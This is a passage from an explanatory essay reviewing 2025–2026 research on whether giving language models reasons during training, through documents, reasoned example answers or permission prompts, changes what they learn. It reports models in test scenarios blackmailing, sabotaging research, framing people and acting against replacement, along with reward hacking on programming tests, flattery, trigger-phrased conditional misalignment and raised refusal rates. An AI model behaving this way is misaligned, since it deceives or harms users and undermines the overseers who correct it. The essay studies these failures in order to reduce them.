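If the manipulator also reports a false total of 10, no agent can refute it from its own request alone. Publishing all the requests would expose the lie, because each agent could check its own entry and anyone could add them up. This reveals everyone's request and requires a long message when there are many agents, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose 1,000 agents hear that they requested 10,000 units, an average of 10 each. If the true average is 5 and requests have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 50 randomly chosen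 requests will usually be within 1 of the truth, and the other 950 agents don't have to reveal theirs.

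## Do AI models behave better when they are given reasons?

Agents that see a price without its cause can misjudge the facts behind it. Similarly, an AI model can learn the wrong goal in training, because its examples and rewards usually fit several goals. The goal it learns affects what it does in situations that the training didn't cover. Giving the model the reasons behind its examples might make it more likely to learn the right goal.

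In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this idea on language models. Most of them measured misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the developer intended, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety checks. The developer, who is the overseer here, can put reasons in documents that the model reads during training, in example answers that it learns to imitate, or in the prompts that come with its training tasks. (Feedback in words can also speed up learning, but these experiments ask what a model learns, not how fast.)

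### One set of examples, two explanations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a model can learn different values from the same examples. They fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on a set of examples in which an assistant states its preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant with these preferences might value affordable things or American things, or might just like those cheeses.

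Before fine-tuning on the same examples of cheese preferences, each copy read documents that explained those preferences. One set of documents gave affordability as the reason, and the other gave American values. After fine-tuning, the copy that read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy that read about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that read the documents but never saw the cheese examples showed these values less consistently.

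If the model had been choosing between only these two explanations, one bit would have been enough. Li and colleagues instead used a collection of documents. They call this stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and teaches the model spec, which describes how the developer wants the model to behave.

They then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers, very different from the test.

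| Model | Misaligned before training | After examples with reasoning | After documents and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column shows the baseline models. Their training follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns from answers that include reasoning about the developer's rules. They therefore saw reasons too, but only in example answers.

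The documents made less difference when there were many examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do equally well, though this saving doesn't count the documents. On Qwen3-32B, enough examples with reasoning brought misalignment close to zero even without the documents, so the test became too easy to reveal any remaining difference. This comparison used only one training run per condition, while the main results used four.

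### Explanations or more rules?

A spec with explanations might work better just because it is longer. To check this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, so an overseer can get some of the same benefit by spelling out more cases.

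The explanations helped more with one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules only** | 20% | 6% |
| **Rules and subrules** | 12% | 2% |
| **Rules and explanations** | 2% | 0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that explanations help a model interpret its rules accurately. Explanations make a large difference for Qwen2.5-32B but a small one for Qwen3-32B, which rarely misused its rules even without them.

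AI companies have had to choose between these approaches without much evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the company's spec as containing "a thorough explanation of our intentions and the reasons behind them". Li and colleagues' comparison supports including explanations, but it doesn't show that detailed rules are a poor alternative, and it didn't test a spec with both.

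### Reasons in the model's own answers

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on examples of good actions with training on examples that also contained good reasoning. Before this training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime 22% of the time on average in invented scenarios.

They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

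They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be honest and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again resisted every time, but more often discussed its values and why the harmful action would be wrong. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
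|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 22% |
| **Correct actions** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Correct actions with reasoning about values** | About 30 million | About 3% |
| **More of the same** | About 85 million | About 1% |
| **Advice to users facing a dilemma** | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These examples look much less like the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios similar to the test. It was especially important that Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

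The reasons in these experiments were part of the model's own answers. The researchers switched off the model's separate thinking stage, so it learned to explain to users why it chose or recommended an action. This differs from an overseer explaining a signal to an agent.

Reasoning may also not be the only cause of the fall from 15% to 3%. The extra instructions asked for honesty, openness and deference to human decisions, so the new answers probably differed in other ways too. The rewriting step improved the answers in general, not just their reasoning.

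Kutasov and colleagues also gave a model reasons more directly, by training it on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The narrators often describe how the characters reach their decisions. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure the reasons caused the drop, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

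### Does the effect survive later training?

Models trained on such documents usually go through further training for other purposes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test in which the effect mostly faded. The researchers trained one version of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) that describe AIs choosing well and explain why they avoid the alternative. They trained a second version on documents about AIs that choose badly, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three to solve mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, without any safety training.

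On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected, with the version given good examples first and the version given bad examples last. In more realistic conversations, the two versions given documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the version given none. When the models worked as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

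This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but they followed the documents with examples of good behaviour, which the OpenAI models did not receive. Li and colleagues found that the documents alone did far less. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapts the method to Gemini 3 Flash, also credits the example chats with instilling the traits robustly.

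Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Training on mathematics and code is a harder test of whether a lesson lasts. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence on this question mixed and cites work in which the effects weakened when models had to resist active pressure.

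### Permission to cheat

Reasons may matter most when a reward is wrong. A model that learns to program by passing tests may find ways to pass them without solving the problem, such as returning the answers the tests expect. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cheating earns the same reward as honest work, and a model that learns to cheat on tests may start to behave badly elsewhere.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose that developers reduce a model's bad behaviour by asking for it during training and leaving the request out when people use the model. They hypothesise that the model then learns to misbehave only on request.

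They tested this by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming answers that worked only for the one test in the prompt. For some models, the training prompts asked for this kind of answer. On ordinary prompts, these models cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, the model did better than before training, although every training answer was a cheat. It could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers.

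The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Unrelated requests, such as asking the model not to write in a certain programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

However, small changes in wording can matter a lot. To prevent flattery, Wichers and colleagues told a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

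Following an earlier experiment by Anthropic researchers, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested such prompts with reinforcement learning in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing those tests. With an ordinary prompt, the model learned to cheat and also became more misaligned in other situations. They measured this misalignment with simulated conversations and with scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

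Other models received the same reward but were told in their prompts that cheating was acceptable for these tasks. They also learned to cheat, yet they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The sentence or two of permission therefore changed what the models learned from the same reward.

The effect may not appear everywhere. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from these prompts. In that replication, models that learned to cheat didn't consistently become misaligned, so any protection would have been hard to detect.

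### Reasons that become triggers

A model can also pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning it on examples in which users requested insecure code for legitimate reasons, such as teaching a security course. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. But when the same questions were phrased as requests for class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

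Permission prompts can have the same problem. In another experiment, the training data contained answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without a special prompt, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the training prompt, they did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which suggests that they responded to the prompt's words more than to its meaning.

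The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the false answers, 21.6% of the answers GPT-4.1 later gave to other questions under the training prompt were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment.

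### The same permission in documents

A developer may not control every prompt in a model's later training, so Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which said that cheating on tests helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then learned to cheat from the same rewards as before, but without the permission in its prompt.

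The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without any permission. On a combined score where higher is worse, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. It also did worse on all ten components.

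Reading the documents had raised the score on one of these components before the model learned to cheat. The overall difference remained when the researchers left that component out.

Such documents can still affect a model. Jose and Stastny trained another model on about 19,000 documents saying that AIs that cheat are consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. After learning to cheat, this model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions than models that had only read the documents or only learned to cheat.

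Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. The model's earlier training had not strongly linked cheating to consequentialism, just as it had not settled whether liking cream cheese meant valuing American things. The model probably did link cheating to bad character from pretraining, and the documents may have strengthened that link by mentioning the two together. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and developers who train on far more documents, or on documents about the specific cheats, might do better.

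An overseer therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it accepts a reason. The wording of a value is also a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 individual values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how each one affected their behaviour on 66 values. They then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were.

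Similarity between the written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was 0.89, so most of the pattern remains unexplained.

### Can a reward be enough?

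Some models learn broadly good behaviour from rewards without any explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded the model for showing them. They trained a second model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

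The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another experiment, the extra conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. For example, it avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the model with the usual training.

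The reward seems to have caused these gains. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of them.

Part of the improvement could come from greater caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the other model. But refusals don't explain the whole result, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused.

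Rewarding a model for cheating or for good traits can therefore affect its behaviour far beyond the training tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that models learn general traits rather than separate responses. A language model's training text already includes a great deal about honest and dishonest characters, so a reward may only need to indicate which kind of character the model should be.

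This process also involved reasons. Each conversation came with written criteria for what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid, and the reward reflected them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a similar setup, where a second model checks each answer against a constitution and turns the result into a reward. The model in training receives only a number, but someone has to write the criteria behind it. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't test whether adding explanations to their rewards would have helped further.

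### From one model to many agents

All these experiments train and test each model separately. None compares agents given only a price or limit with agents also given the reason for it, and none measures whether a group of agents divides resources or work more efficiently. A model that has learned not to blackmail an engineer may still misinterpret a rise in the price of processor time.

Explanations in documents are also much longer than the signals studied earlier. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens, while a 90-bit broadcast can carry nine prices. The overseer doesn't have to write all of that text, because a language model can generate the documents from a much shorter spec. Copies of a trained model also share what it has learned, so 41 million tokens spread over 1,000 copies come to 41,000 per agent.

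But training can only convey reasons that the overseer knows in advance. If the price of tin rises this morning because a mine has closed, the overseer has to send the agents that reason in a new message. The permission prompts show that a sentence or two can change what a model learns, but the model saw them repeatedly, alongside its training tasks. The experiments don't show how much a short reason would help agents that receive it once, after training.

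Copies of a model may also share its weaknesses. If certain words trigger misaligned behaviour in one copy, an overseer that includes them in a broadcast could trigger it in all the copies at once.
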